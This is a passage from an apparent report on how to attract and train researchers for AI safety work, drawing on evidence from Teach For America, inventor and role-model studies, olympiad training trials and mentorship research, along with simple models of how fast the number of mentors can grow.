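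Observers could easily recognise TFA's growth as a change in status because they knew what share of each elite university's students applied. Nobody seems to have published similar figures for AI safety, such as the share of olympiad medallists who apply to fellowships. Data on how often people turn down a trading firm or a capabilities team for a safety job would also help. A rise in either figure could still reflect pay or growing worry about AI rather than status.

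Safety fellowships are competitive, last a limited time and have a moral purpose, which are some of the things that made TFA attractive. They also teach skills that frontier labs want, so some applicants may see them mainly as a way into a lab. A prestigious award does not necessarily change what its winner does next. For example, narrowly winning an olympiad medal had no clear effect on later careers in mathematics.

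### When status moves

Recruiting through prestige risks attracting people who come for the status and leave when another field has more of it. TFA lost its appeal almost as fast as it had gained it. Applications reached a record 57,226 in 2013, but Education Week (2016) reported around 37,000 for 2016. The number of new teachers fell by about 73 percent, from nearly 6,000 in 2013 to 1,616 in 2022.

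A change in status probably contributed. Brown, reporting for the Washington Post, found that interest in Teach For America (TFA) had fallen especially steeply at the most selective colleges, where students had begun to ask whether it was good for the children or only for its recruits. But the economy was also recovering, and graduates of those colleges had the best alternatives. Teaching as a whole was also losing appeal. Chalkbeat's *As pandemic complicates recruitment, Teach For America's incoming class expected to hit* reports that enrolment in all American teacher training fell 18 percent over the eight years to 2018. The pandemic then made both teaching and recruiting harder.

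TFA's chief executive, Aneesh Sohoni, partly blames its decline on the strong pull of finance, consulting and technology on campus. He told Hess (2026), in *Teach For America's New CEO*, that the number of new teachers had risen 43 percent in three years. It is now about 2,300, still far below its peak. Burleigh links the recovery to a shortage of entry-level office jobs, so it may owe as much to a lack of alternatives as to renewed prestige.

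The evidence on who stayed is more encouraging than these figures on who joined, although TFA teachers do leave sooner than others. Will describes a study in Indianapolis by the research organisation RAND, which found that teachers from other routes were about 27 percentage points more likely than TFA teachers to stay for a third year. But many TFA recruits had never planned to stay that long. NCTQ's *Fear of commitment?* describes a survey of 2,000 alumni in which more than half had not intended to teach beyond the two years, yet about two thirds did. Alumni who still taught may have been more likely to respond.

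Dobbie and Fryer provide a better test of whether taking part in TFA changes people. TFA began to admit people by a single interview score in 2007, so the study compared applicants just above and just below the cut-off. Serving made people 43 percentage points more likely to work in education a year after their two years of service ended. Only 31 percent of the 2007 applicants answered the survey, but response rates were similar on both sides of the cut-off. Results for earlier cohorts, obtained with a different method, suggest that the effect lasts.

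Neither study tested whether status had initially attracted people. The offer-letter experiment comes closer, because the extra recruits joined after learning how many others had joined. If they had weak reasons for being there, the effect should have faded as they quit. By the start of the second year, 58 percent of those who received the usual letter were still teaching for TFA, and the share was about 3 points higher among those who received the extra sentence. The people it persuaded did not leave unusually fast, at least over that period.

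A safety organisation should be more cautious than these results suggest. A teacher who loses interest has to look for a different kind of work, but a safety researcher can often take the same skills to a capabilities team for more money. TFA recruits also had two years in a classroom to come to care about the work, much longer than a fellowship of a few weeks or months allows.

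## Early exposure to a field's ideas

People have to know a job exists before they can admire it or weigh its salary. None of the Harvard and Stanford students Binder and colleagues interviewed knew what management consulting was when they arrived at university, but recruiters soon told them. Exposure, meaning contact with a field's people or ideas before choosing a career, may therefore matter more for an obscure field than for a famous one.

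Children who are already interested in a field seek out exposure to its ideas, so it is hard to tell how much the exposure itself influences them. The best evidence comes from a study of American inventors.

### Where inventors grew up

*Who Becomes an Inventor in America?* (Bell, Chetty and colleagues, 2019) linked US patent records to tax records to get data on 1.2 million inventors. For people born in the early 1980s, the tax records also showed their parents' income and where the family lived.

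Children from the richest 1 percent of families were ten times as likely to become inventors as children from families with below-median incomes. Bell and colleagues had math scores for children who went to school in New York City. Those who scored high in third grade, at about age eight, were much more likely to become inventors, but differences in scores explained less than a third of the gap between richer and poorer children. High-scoring children from poorer families seldom became inventors. Similarly, IMO contestants from poorer countries were less likely to become mathematicians than equally high scorers from rich countries.

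Richer children also tend to live near more inventors. To find out whether living near them matters, Bell and colleagues looked at children whose families had moved. Suppose two families leave the same city for Austin, which has many inventors, one when their child is 5 and the other when theirs is 16. Both families chose Austin, so they probably have much in common, but the first child spends eleven more years there. In a simplified form, the comparison estimates:

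y = a(m) + b(m) × p

Here y is the child's chance of becoming an inventor, p is the rate of invention in the place the family moved to, and m is the child's age at the move. If growing up near inventors makes a difference, b should be larger for children who moved young, whereas it should be the same at every age if all that matters is which families choose such places. Bell and colleagues found that children who moved to a high-innovation area when young were more likely to become inventors.

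The technologies that the children later worked on make it less likely that this result reflects better schools, or parents who hurry to move because they are ambitious for their children. Among adults living in Boston, those who had grown up in Silicon Valley were especially likely to patent in computing, while those who had grown up in Minneapolis, which has many makers of medical devices, were especially likely to patent in medical devices. The pattern held across several hundred narrow classes of technology, and children also tended to invent in the same class as their parents.

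A good school, an ambitious parent or high general ability should raise a child's chances of inventing in general, but would not obviously turn the child towards medical devices rather than computers. The pattern was also specific to gender. Girls were more likely to invent in a technology if more women in their area had invented in it, but the number of men who had done so made no such difference. Bell and colleagues calculated that if girls had as much contact with female inventors as boys have with male ones, the gender gap in invention would halve.

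The family result is less convincing than the neighbourhood one, because a father who designs heart valves may pass on a taste for anatomy as well as knowledge of the trade. Comparing adults who live in the same city rules out the explanation that people just take whatever jobs are nearby, but a student from Minneapolis may still have had a summer job at a device company or a family friend who could recommend her. The study can't separate such practical help from inspiration. The youngest inventors in the study had only reached their early thirties, so exposure might partly affect how soon people invent rather than whether they do.

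Patents are also a poor record of AI research, much of which appears as papers or stays secret. But if the effect of exposure is that specific, a summer course in machine learning is likely to produce machine-learning engineers, most of whom will do capabilities work, unless the students also meet safety researchers.

Bell and colleagues also built a model of inventors' careers, which implies that greater childhood exposure to invention could raise innovation more than tax cuts would, though they did not observe this directly. Higher rewards affect only people who already consider invention as a career, and the most successful inventors earn so much that a somewhat lower tax rate hardly changes their decision. The same reasoning would apply to safety salaries, because a student who has never heard of a safety organisation cannot respond to what it pays.

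### Short visits by role models

Moving families to recruit researchers is impractical, but classroom visits are cheap. Several experiments have tested these visits by randomly choosing which students receive one. Most were meant to bring more women into fields that have few.

*Gender Differences in the Choice of Major* (Porter and Serra, 2020) studied introductory economics classes at a private university in Texas. Two women who had studied economics there each gave a 15-minute talk on why they had chosen the subject and what they had done since. The talks raised the share of women who went on to major in economics by 8 percentage points, from a base of 9 percent. Many of these women had planned to major in lower-paying subjects.

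An effect that large from half an hour of talking calls for some caution. The experiment covered about 1,400 students in only a dozen or so classes, so one unusually keen class could shift the result. The speakers were also far from typical graduates, because two female economics students had shortlisted and interviewed alumnae, then picked the two with the most interesting work and the most charisma.

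A much larger French trial found smaller effects. *How Effective are Female Role Models in Steering Girls towards STEM?* (Breda, Grenet and colleagues, 2023) followed 19,451 students at 98 high schools in and around Paris. Half of the classes had a one-hour visit from one of 56 women with scientific careers. Among girls in the final year of the science track, the visits raised enrolment in selective science and engineering programmes from about 11 to 14 percent, and in male-dominated subjects such as mathematics, physics and computing from about 17 to 20 percent. The gains were mostly among girls who were good at mathematics. The effects on boys were small and could have been due to chance.

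In a class with 16 girls, an effect of 3.1 percentage points means one more girl enrols in a selective programme for every two visits. That is a good result for two hours of a scientist's time. The visits made no detectable difference among students two years younger, who were about to choose their high-school track, possibly because girls already made up 47 percent of the science track and there was less of a gap to close. Earlier contact is not always better, and a visit may have the most effect on students who are about to make a decision and have the marks to act on it.

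Answers to a later questionnaire suggest that the visits worked more by changing what the girls knew about scientific work than by making them enjoy science. The students thought better of scientific jobs, were more likely to believe that such jobs pay well, and were less likely to think them hard to combine with a family. They did not report liking science more, and their exam results did not improve.

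The visitors' slides on how few women work in science had unintended effects. Afterwards, students were more likely to agree that women dislike science and face discrimination there. Visitors who talked less about the shortage of women and more about what a scientific career is like had larger effects on enrolment.

About half of the visitors were doctoral or postdoctoral researchers, and the rest were researchers at the cosmetics company L'Oréal, whose foundation ran the programme. The L'Oréal researchers raised enrolment in selective programmes more than the academics did. This comparison is weaker than the main one because the women signed up for classes first come, first served, although Breda and colleagues found that the two groups had visited similar students. If the difference is real, a safety organisation might do better to send someone with an established job than a doctoral student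 whose future is uncertain.

### When exposure pushes people away

These visitors all came to promote their own fields. Asanov, Åstebro and colleagues tried a more balanced approach in Ecuador. Their online videos followed male and female scientists and entrepreneurs through a working day and showed the difficulties as well as the rewards. The World Bank reports a sample of 29,243 students in their final year of school. According to *Role models at scale*, a researcher's account of the project, students who engaged with the videos shifted from science and engineering towards business subjects.

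The researcher thinks the videos most likely helped students judge more realistically where they could succeed. Many students thought that a science degree would be harder than a business degree, and that women had fewer opportunities in scientific jobs. But the videos also promoted entrepreneurship, which students may have found more appealing than science. The conditions were also unusual, because during the pandemic some students got lessons only when teachers brought the lessons to their homes or gathered students near free Wi-Fi.

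The same thing could happen to AI safety. A frank account of the work would include research that may turn out not to matter and problems with no agreed measure of success. Some students would lose interest, but they might have left within a year anyway. *Role models at scale* argues for realistic previews because people who find that a field is nothing like what they expected tend to leave it.

### Do the effects last?

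Choosing a subject is only a step towards a career. In Shu's MIT data, many mathematics and physics graduates end up in finance. Few of the role-model experiments have tracked participants into their careers.

In one study, the effect of working with a role model lasted six years. *The Role Model Effect Is Real*, a research summary from the Stockholm School of Entrepreneurship, describes a 2026 paper by Bechthold, Huber and Eddleston, who randomly assigned business students to teams that worked with male or female entrepreneurs. Women who had worked with a female entrepreneur were 10 percent more likely to start their careers in young companies. Working alongside someone is much closer contact than hearing a talk, so we can infer little from this result about whether the effect of a classroom visit would last as long.

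In Somalia, Serra found that visits by female role models to primary schools had a large effect on pupils' attitudes to gender equality after six months, but none on their hopes of going to university. After two and four years, the effects on pupils' survey answers had shrunk and were no longer distinguishable from chance. Yet teachers reported that more pupils from the visited schools had enrolled in high school and fewer had married early. A change in behaviour can apparently outlast the change in opinion that might explain it, so a survey of attitudes a year after an event could miss or exaggerate its main effect.

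The Texas talks took place in the spring of 2016, and most of the students have probably been working for several years. Porter and Serra (2025), in *The Labor Market Impacts of a College Role Model Intervention*, registered a plan to look the students up on LinkedIn and compare their jobs and estimated salaries, but have not posted results. They expect to find 70 to 80 percent of the students. Only 15 to 25 percent of those found will have heard the talks, and some of these will be men, so only a large effect on women's careers is likely to show up clearly.

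### A day as a particle physicist

Since 2005, universities and research institutes have held one-day "masterclasses" in particle physics, which now reach about 13,000 pupils a year. They are one of the longest-running efforts to show teenagers what research is like, but they have no control group. After morning lectures, the pupils analyse real data from experiments such as those at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. In one exercise, each pupil examines 50 particle collisions and looks for pairs of tracks left by a decaying Z boson. Fifty collisions are too few to show much, but when the pupils pool their results with those of other schools by videoconference, a peak appears at the Z boson's mass.

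Kekeláková and Tomášik (2023), in *On the long-term impact of non-formal learning in particle physics*, asked Slovak and Czech participants in a particle physics masterclass what they had gone on to do. Most had attended between 2011 and 2015. The main result, published in a later report on the same survey, *Bridging the gap between cutting-edge science and school* (Tomášik, Kekeláková and colleagues, 2024), was that 35 percent said the masterclass had influenced their decision to study physics or a related subject.

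That percentage is based on replies from 71 people, about 25 of whom reported an influence. Nearly 1,000 participants had filled in a paper questionnaire on the day, 484 had left an email address, and 351 of those addresses still worked. People who remembered the day fondly were probably more likely to reply. If none of the 280 who did not reply had been influenced, the share of those reached would be 7 percent.

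The answers varied with what people had wanted beforehand. Those with no ambition to study particle physics mostly reported no influence, and those who had already settled on it reported little, presumably because they needed no persuading. The effect appeared among the undecided. This fits the French trial, where the visits influenced girls who already had the marks for a scientific career, and it suggests that a talk on AI safety would have the most effect on students who already like technical problems but haven't decided which to work on.

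Even so, more than half of the respondents worked outside research and development, and computing was by far the most common line of work. One respondent praised the event and added that IT pays better.

Kekeláková and Tomášik also surveyed young particle physicists in the two countries and received 19 replies from a community of about 125. The physicists gave a different picture of the masterclass. Most said it had influenced them, and 6 of the 19 had attended with no ambition to study particle physics. But the survey cannot show how often a masterclass converts uninterested pupils, because tens or hundreds of them attend and it finds only the few who changed their minds.

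### Training for gifted students

The students in these studies were mostly able but not exceptional. In *Developing Math Talent Worldwide*, Agarwal and Gaule (2026) studied a group much closer to future olympiad medallists. Olympiad organisations in 44 countries nominated 620 students, who typically ranked among the top 20 in their national competition. Half of them, chosen at random, received a free 18-week online course in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting. The course came from Art of Problem Solving, the company that has trained most recent members of the American IMO team. The other half received the company's e-book on the same material and a study plan.

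Students offered the course scored 0.16 standard deviations higher on a final exam. This average conceals a sharp split. About half of those with a place did a week's work or less, and only 15 percent kept going to the end. On average, the offer led to about one month of active work. Dividing the effect of the offer by the extra work it caused gives the effect of a month:

0.16 / 1 ≈ 0.16 standard deviations per month

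Agarwal and Gaule estimate a gain of roughly 0.66 standard deviations over the whole course, which lasts about four and a half months. This estimate assumes that every month adds the same amount and that the offer helped only students who did the work. Both assumptions are plausible, but few students stayed long enough for the first to be tested.

About 40 percent of the students in each group skipped the final exam, and the main analysis counts them as scoring zero. The result holds under most other ways of treating them. It stops being statistically significant only if the absentees are assumed to have done better than three quarters of the control group, which is unlikely because they tended to have weaker entrance scores and had done less of the work. Of the students in the trial, 39 later competed at the IMO. Those who had been offered the course scored 2.8 points higher on combinatorics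 than the control group, which averaged 6.0, and no higher on other topics. The sample is small, but a gain only in combinatorics is what the course would be expected to produce.

The trial measured learning, so it does not show whether the course led anyone towards or away from a career in mathematics. It does show that access alone is not enough to engage many very able teenagers. Half the students hardly took part, even though they had volunteered, their national organisations had picked them, and a third of them could win $500. Their background, test scores and experience explained only about 9 percent of the differences in how long they persisted. Agarwal and Gaule, who co-founded the non-profit that ran the programme, suggest offering a first step to many students and then investing more in those who keep going.

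For AI safety, that would favour a cheap introductory course with wide admission, followed by more expensive help for those who finish it. Students might still need support from people around them. In Agarwal and Gaule's study, the course had a larger effect on students who had scored above the median on the entrance test. The estimates were also higher in capital cities and in countries with strong olympiad traditions, though these two differences could be chance. Agarwal and Gaule had hoped that the course would help most where training was scarce. The effect of working closely with one experienced researcher is a separate question.

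### How people first met AI safety

The available surveys mostly cover effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and from which many people have entered AI safety. In the 2022 EA Survey, run by the research group Rethink Priorities, about 23 percent of respondents had first heard of the movement from someone they knew, about 14 percent from 80,000 Hours, and 13 percent from a book, article or blog post. When asked what had been important in getting them involved, well over half named 80,000 Hours. People may often hear of the movement from a friend and then find the reasons and practical advice on a website such as 80,000 Hours.

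In 2020, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a large funder of AI safety, surveyed just over 200 people it thought were doing, or likely to do, valuable work on the long-term future, including AI safety. On average, they had first heard of effective altruism or related ideas at age 20, and about a fifth had done so between 15 and 17.

The average of about 20 depends heavily on the field's history, so it is not by itself a good reason to focus on reaching people at that age. A 45-year-old in 2020 could not have read about effective altruism at 20, because the movement did not exist. A 17-year-old who had just discovered it would not yet have had a career for the funder to notice. The survey also came before ChatGPT, which made AI a subject of everyday conversation. Many people who have joined the field since then were probably adults with jobs when they first thought seriously about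 it.

People can work on AI without encountering safety research. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found that only 21 percent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as avoiding being switched off. Yet 78 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

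The 21 percent probably understates how many experts had met the argument, since an expert can know an idea without knowing its name. But people who agree to answer a survey about AI risk are likely to be more interested in it than their colleagues, which could make the figure too high. Field also found that the least concerned experts were the least familiar with such concepts. Unfamiliarity could cause the lack of concern, or unconcerned people may not read about the subject. These findings don't show whether learning about the risk leads anyone to change jobs.

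### What surveys of those who stayed cannot show

Surveys of people in a field have the same weakness as the sample of 19 particle physicists, because they leave out people who were put off the field. Suppose 1,000 students hear a talk on AI safety, and 30 of them would have entered the field without it. The talk persuades 20 others to enter but puts off 15 of the 30, who find it far-fetched. Ten years later, 35 of the students work in AI safety, five more than if there had been no talk. In a survey of those 35, 20 of them, or 57 percent, credit the talk, but the 15 who were put off aren't there to report it.

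People can also misremember how they came to their careers. Kekeláková and Tomášik asked adults what ambitions they had held as teenagers about ten years earlier, and someone who became a physicist may well remember being keener on physics than she was. A safety researcher may name the book that persuaded her and forget the friend who lent it to her, or name the website that everyone in the field names. A widely used source will also be credited often, even if most of the people who used it would have found the same ideas elsewhere.

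Some of these problems are avoidable. The masterclass organisers had kept the sheets that pupils filled in on the day, and could link 36 of them to the pupils' later answers. In that small group, plans made just after the masterclass roughly matched later careers, most clearly in computing and physics, though a few people who had planned something else became physicists. An AI safety course could ask its students at the start what they expect to do, then contact all of them some years later, including those who dropped out.

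### Programmes for secondary-school students

Several programmes have tried to reach exceptional students before university. SPARC, a free US summer camp for mathematically gifted teenagers, has taught subjects such as probability, game theory and the psychology of reasoning since 2012. Several of its instructors have worked on AI safety. In 2022, the Atlas Fellowship offered $50,000 scholarships and a summer programme. Former participants work in AI safety, but these programmes select students who are good at mathematics and curious about big problems, and such students were already more likely than most to enter the field.

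A trial of a similar kind of programme had encouraging results. World Economic Forum's *How summer schools boost STEM students* (2022) describes how Cohodes, Ho and Robles randomly offered high-achieving American students places in three science and engineering programmes in the summers of 2014 to 2016. The programmes were for students from groups underrepresented in these fields. Students offered a place were more likely to enrol in a university and to graduate, and the programmes increased the number of science and engineering degrees. But the programmes lasted longer than a classroom visit, and they also helped students get into university at all, which most olympiad contestants don't need.

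A safety camp with more good applicants than places could run the same test by drawing lots among those it rates about equally, but it would need many students. If 5 percent of the students without a place later did safety work and a place doubled that share to 10 percent, the camp would need about 430 students in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. A camp that admits 60 students a year by lottery would take about seven years to reach that, and would then have to wait for the last of them to start work. It would learn something sooner by recording what its applicants chose to study and where they first interned.

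## Mentorship

A classroom visit lasts about an hour, while a mentor may guide a student through real research for years. This longer commitment gives mentors more influence over where students end up, but also makes them much scarcer than speakers.

### What a mentor passes on

Suppose Omar, a former olympiad medallist, spends a year working under an experienced safety researcher. She teaches him to design experiments and find the errors in them. She improves his taste in problems by talking him out of a neat project whose result would change nobody's mind. She also introduces him to people doing similar work elsewhere, and when one of them is hiring, she vouches that he can run a project alone.

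Skill, taste, a reference and contacts all help Omar get a job, but they differ in how much they help the field. Skill and taste make his research better wherever he works. A reference may just give him a post that would otherwise have gone to someone equally good, though it helps the field if it prevents a bad hire. Contacts may also just get him a post, but they can lead to collaborations that improve his research.

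It is hard to tell which of these matters most, because a student gets them together from the same person, and the researchers with the best taste often have the best contacts too. There is also a strong selection effect, because ambitious students seek out leading researchers, who take the most promising of them. Students who do well under a famous mentor might have done equally well with someone else.

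### Do trainees adopt their advisers' attitudes?

Liu, Stuart and Azoulay (2017) addressed part of this problem in *Social Influence Given (Partially) Deliberate Matching*. They followed biomedical scientists from their training into their careers and asked whether advisers who patent their discoveries produce trainees who do the same. They point out that people choose each other for a few qualities and are then influenced by other qualities they had not considered. For example, a young biologist may pick an adviser for research on cell division and discover only later that the adviser spends a lot of time with companies.

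Some trainees will still have wanted a commercially minded adviser, so the study had to correct for that. One of its methods gives more weight to people whose adviser was an unlikely match for them. Suppose there are 100 trainees who are interested in business and 100 who are not. Of the first group, 80 go to advisers who patent, and of the second group, 20 do. Suppose also that advisers have no influence at all, and that 30 percent of the first group and 10 percent of the second will later patent whoever trains them. The shares who patent are then:

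Advisers who patent: (80 × 0.3 + 20 × 0.1) / 100 = 26 percent

Advisers who do not: (20 × 0.3 + 80 × 0.1) / 100 = 14 percent

The adviser has no effect here, although the difference between the two shares looks like a large one. Weighting each trainee by the inverse of their chance of getting the adviser they got removes this false effect. The 80 then count 1.25 times each and the 20 count five times each, so both kinds of adviser have the same mix of trainees and both shares become 20 percent.

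Weighting corrects only for differences researchers have measured, and a taste for business can be hard to measure. Liu and colleagues therefore also used an instrumental variable, something that affects which adviser a person gets but does not otherwise influence whether she patents. With both methods, trainees took on their advisers' patenting habits, and qualitative evidence supported the same conclusion.

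If attitudes to AI risk spread in the same way, a machine learning professor who takes safety seriously could influence students who came to study machine learning. Such a professor might bring more new people into safety work than a mentor at a safety fellowship, whose students have already chosen the subject. Equally, a student who cares about safety but joins a capabilities group for its technical strength may gradually adopt its priorities. But attitudes to risk may spread less readily than patenting, which is easier to observe and earns money.

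In Eesley and Wang's *Social Influence in Career Choice*, students in an entrepreneurship class were randomly assigned a mentor who either was or was not an entrepreneur, which removes the matching problem. Those with an entrepreneur were more likely to go into entrepreneurial careers, particularly to join a young company. The effect was greatest for students whose parents were not entrepreneurs, probably because they had the most to learn from a mentor about what such a career is like. Most students who might go into AI safety are probably in a similar position. But people who sign up for an entrepreneurship class are already curious about entrepreneurship, so the experiment does not show that a mentor can interest someone who is indifferent.

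### Students whose professors were dismissed

The best evidence on whether good teachers produce better researchers comes from Nazi Germany. In 1933 and 1934, the government removed about 18 percent of the country's mathematics professors from their posts, according to Times Higher Education's *A lesson from history* (2010). Göttingen lost Emmy Noether and Richard Courant, while some other departments lost nobody. Students who had already enrolled could not have foreseen which departments would lose professors, so their ambition does not explain which of them lost good teachers.

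Waldinger (2010), in *Quality Matters*, used these dismissals to estimate what the quality of a department's professors does for its doctoral students. The logic is a division. Suppose the dismissals lowered average quality at one department by half a standard deviation, and its students' chance of publishing their dissertation in a top journal then fell by 6.5 percentage points compared with students elsewhere. The effect of a full standard deviation would be:

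6.5 / 0.5 = 13 percentage points

Waldinger's estimate for that outcome was in fact 13 percentage points. A rise of one standard deviation in faculty quality also increased a student's chance of becoming a full professor by 10 percentage points and of ever being cited by 16, and it added 6.3 lifetime citations.

Among students who lost a supervisor halfway through a doctorate, those with highly cited professors suffered most, Times Higher Education reports. Disruption alone doesn't seem to explain this, since it should have hurt the students of obscure professors about as much.

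The dismissals do not isolate the effect of any one of the four things a mentor passes on. A student in Göttingen lost at once Courant's teaching, his judgement of problems, and a recommendation from one of the best-known mathematicians in Germany. The study also measured the quality of whole departments, so part of the effect may come from lectures and seminars by professors who never supervised the student.

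Waldinger's companion study, *Peer Effects in Science*, suggests that local colleagues matter less as researchers get older. The quality of the local department made no difference to how much established professors produced, but the quality of their co-authors did, wherever those co-authors worked. Waldinger's explanation is that young researchers do not yet have a professional network outside their own university. A beginner in AI safety may therefore gain a lot from moving to a city with many good safety researchers, while someone with 15 years of experience could work almost anywhere if she kept her collaborators.

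### Students of future prizewinners

Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi (2020), in *Mentorship and Protégé Success in STEM Fields*, come closest to isolating taste. They assembled the academic family trees of nearly 40,000 scientists in biomedicine, chemistry, mathematics and physics, and grouped mentors who had similar records and attracted similar students. In each group, one mentor later won a major prize. They compared students who trained before the award, so the prize could not have attracted them.

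Students of the future prizewinners were two to four times as likely as the matched students to win prizes, enter the US National Academy of Sciences or become stars of their field. The most successful worked on their own topics and wrote only a small fraction of their papers with their mentor. This suggests they had learned how to find an important problem, because students who had mainly learned a technique or depended on the mentor's name would have stayed closer to the mentor's work.

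The matching is weaker evidence than a dismissal or a random draw, because a sharp student can often tell which of two equally cited professors has the better ideas, and such students would probably do well anyway. The mentor's later prize could also help a former student, since prizewinners nominate people for other prizes. Major prizes are also so rare that a student with four times the usual chance of winning one will still almost certainly not win.

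### Olympiad medallists in Kaiming He's laboratory

*Where have the international math olympiad gold medalists ended up* reports that many Chinese math olympiad medallists joined Kaiming He's lab after he moved from Facebook's AI research group to MIT in 2024, but it gives no figure. He is best known for residual networks, a 2015 design that made it possible to train much deeper neural networks and that most modern AI models still use.

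The effect on the supply of AI researchers depends on what these medallists would otherwise have done. Suppose ten medallists joined the lab. If eight would have worked in another AI group, one would have become a mathematician and one a trader, then He's arrival brought two people into AI and moved eight within it. The eight may also have become better researchers, but counting all ten would overstate how many people He brought into AI.

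Much of the movement seems to have been within AI. MIT was already popular with IMO gold medallists before He arrived, and he arrived just after ChatGPT had made AI far more attractive to students everywhere. Any well-known AI professor who joined MIT in 2024 would probably have found medallists interested in working with them.

The career of Xianbang Wang, one of these medallists, shows how hard it is to tell whether a student's interest in a field came before the mentor. Wang won gold at the IMO in 2024 and had won two silver medals in China's national informatics olympiad by 2022. An earlier version of Wang's CV says the research with He began in February 2025, when Wang was still in a pre-college programme at Tsinghua University. Wang then enrolled at MIT, and by December 2025 was a joint lead author on a paper from He's lab. The choice of MIT may well reflect He's influence. But Wang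 had been programming competitively for years, and may already have been interested in deep learning. The CV doesn't show whether this was so, because it was written after the research began.

A better test would be to count medallists in every AI group at MIT before and after 2024. If He mostly moved people within AI, the other groups should have gained fewer medallists than similar groups at universities He did not join. If He brought people in from mathematics, the mathematics department should have lost medallists.

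He may have enlarged the field in a less visible way. A researcher at a company has few formal students, while a professor can take on undergraduates, doctoral students and postdocs. He's web page invites prospective interns and postdocs to email him directly. If the number of supervisors limits how many AI researchers are trained, a supervisor who moves from a company to a university adds training places, even if the first people to fill them would have gone into AI anyway.

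Those places are in capabilities research. Wang describes the work as improving the performance of generative models, which produce images and other content. But an equally admired safety researcher who moved to MIT might attract the same students.

### Why experienced supervisors are scarce in AI safety

In the last quarter of 2025, John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, mostly in technical AI safety. They said the field has plenty of talented juniors but too few senior people to supervise them. Each senior researcher can guide only a few juniors well, so an organisation with money to spare may still be unable to take on more. Such organisations hire people who need little supervision and can contribute immediately.

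This policy makes references very important. The interviewees valued experience of working with a candidate, whether their own or a trusted colleague's, more than credentials, interviews and even publications. They gave little weight to ordinary academic recommendations, because "every professor says their students are brilliant".

A simple calculation shows why they care who is recommending. Suppose 20 percent of candidates can work independently. A professor who praises everyone leaves that estimate at 20 percent. If a mentor recommends 80 percent of the independent candidates and 10 percent of the others, the chance that a recommended candidate is independent is:

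(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1) ≈ 67 percent

The shortage of supervisors therefore means that fewer juniors get trained and fewer have anyone to vouch for them. An olympiad medallist from a country without safety researchers may be as able as one from Berkeley but have nobody whose recommendation a hiring manager would trust. MATS suggests that mentors fill in a standard evaluation of each fellow, covering qualities such as research taste, speed and independence.

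The interviewees disagreed about how long it takes to judge someone. Some found three-month fellowships too short to tell who can work independently and who works well only under close supervision. Others wanted four-week trials, which would let them assess four or five times as many people but would produce less research. A mentor could write a reference after four weeks, but would have little time to teach.

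They found research taste the most essential skill and the hardest to teach. Most technical organisations wanted people who could quickly run experiments on an existing research agenda, but a majority expected people who create new agendas to become more valuable within two years, as AI took over more of the routine work. They also said that senior engineers got far more out of AI tools, because juniors often accepted badly designed code that someone then had to rewrite. If they are right, mentors will spend less time teaching technique and more time teaching judgement. But judgement could also become harder to learn, because beginners have traditionally developed it by doing the routine work that AI would take over.

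In policy work, mentors teach people how government operates, including which agency matters and when a proposal has a chance. The interviewees thought people could learn little of this from reading and needed experience inside government. The study included fewer policy interviews, so this finding is less certain.

MATS describes the study as a synthesis of impressions. Employers in most fields would prefer experienced staff, and a manager who says juniors take too much time has not measured what they would contribute. MATS also runs a fellowship that depends on donations, so it benefits if people believe mentored training is the answer. Some large organisations had supervisors to spare but were held back by internal headcount limits. The study updates 31 interviews that yams, Jones and colleagues carried out in early 2024. When a reader asked how well the earlier predictions had held up,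 MATS replied that it had not formally checked.

### How fast can the number of mentors grow?

If mentors are the bottleneck, the field can grow only as fast as it produces them. Suppose each mentor trains m people every t years, and a share s of those people become mentors as soon as their training ends. If nobody leaves, then N mentors become N(1 + ms) after t years, and the yearly growth rate is:

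g = (1 + ms)^(1/t) − 1

With three trainees every three years, one in five of whom becomes a mentor, ms is 0.6 and g is about 17 percent.

That is optimistic, because mentors leave and new researchers are rarely ready to supervise at once. If they need another three years of experience, today's new mentors come from the trainees of the previous period. The growth factor per three-year period, λ, then solves:

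λ² = (1 − d)λ + ms

Here d is the share of mentors who leave in each period. The table shows how these changes affect the growth rate. All inputs are illustrative.

| Assumptions (one trainee in five becomes a mentor) | Growth in mentors per year | Years to double |
|---|---|---|
| Three trainees per mentor every three years | 17% | 4.4 |
| The same, but a fifth of mentors leave every three years | 12% | 6.2 |
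| Nobody leaves, but trainees need three more years before they can mentor | 12% | 5.9 |
| A fifth leave and trainees need three more years | 8% | 8.6 |
| Four trainees per mentor, nobody leaves and there is no delay | 22% | 3.5 |

The estimates given earlier put AI safety's recent growth at about 25 to 40 percent a year. If the field grew by 25 percent a year and the number of mentors by 17 percent, there would be about 39 percent more people per mentor after five years. Either each person would get less guidance, or organisations would become even more reluctant to hire anyone who needed it.

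The last row of the table shows the appeal of making each mentor's time go further, which MATS tries to do by employing research managers. According to MATS's job advertisement *Research Manager*, these managers talk to fellows and mentors about what a project needs, comment on papers and make sure there is a workable plan to finish. This could let a mentor take four people instead of three. But growth depends on m multiplied by s, so doubling the number of trainees doesn't increase growth if each gets so little attention that the share who become mentors halves.

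Short fellowships train more people per mentor, but each person gets less time. At MATS, each mentor has about 1.2 fellows per cohort. If every mentor took part once a year and nobody left, mentors would increase by 25 percent a year only if about one fellow in five became a mentor:

0.25 / 1.2 ≈ 0.21

A few months of training will rarely be enough for that, so most of these fellows would need further supervision from the same small group of senior people in their first jobs.

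The value of s is the most important unknown, and nobody seems to have measured it for AI safety. It also affects how much effort should go into recruiting exceptional people. If medallists were twice as likely as other trainees to become good mentors, training one would add twice as much to the field's future capacity, on top of any research the medallist did. But supervising well takes patience and taste in problems, which olympiads don't test.

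The field can also recruit experienced researchers. If it had 100 mentors, recruiting ten senior researchers a year from universities and industry would at first add 10 percentage points to its annual growth rate. At 300 mentors, the same ten would add only about 3 points, so outside recruitment helps most while the field is small. Senior recruits would have to learn which safety problems matter, but most already know how to supervise. Waldinger's results for established professors suggest that a safety organisation should let senior recruits keep working with their old co-authors, even those who stay in other fields.

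## Concern about AI risk as a reason to change career

Many AI researchers think the dangers of AI deserve more attention but have never worked on them. A researcher can know the argument that advanced AI might cause a catastrophe without believing it, or believe it without thinking she should change jobs. Even if she thinks she should, she still needs an offer she can accept.

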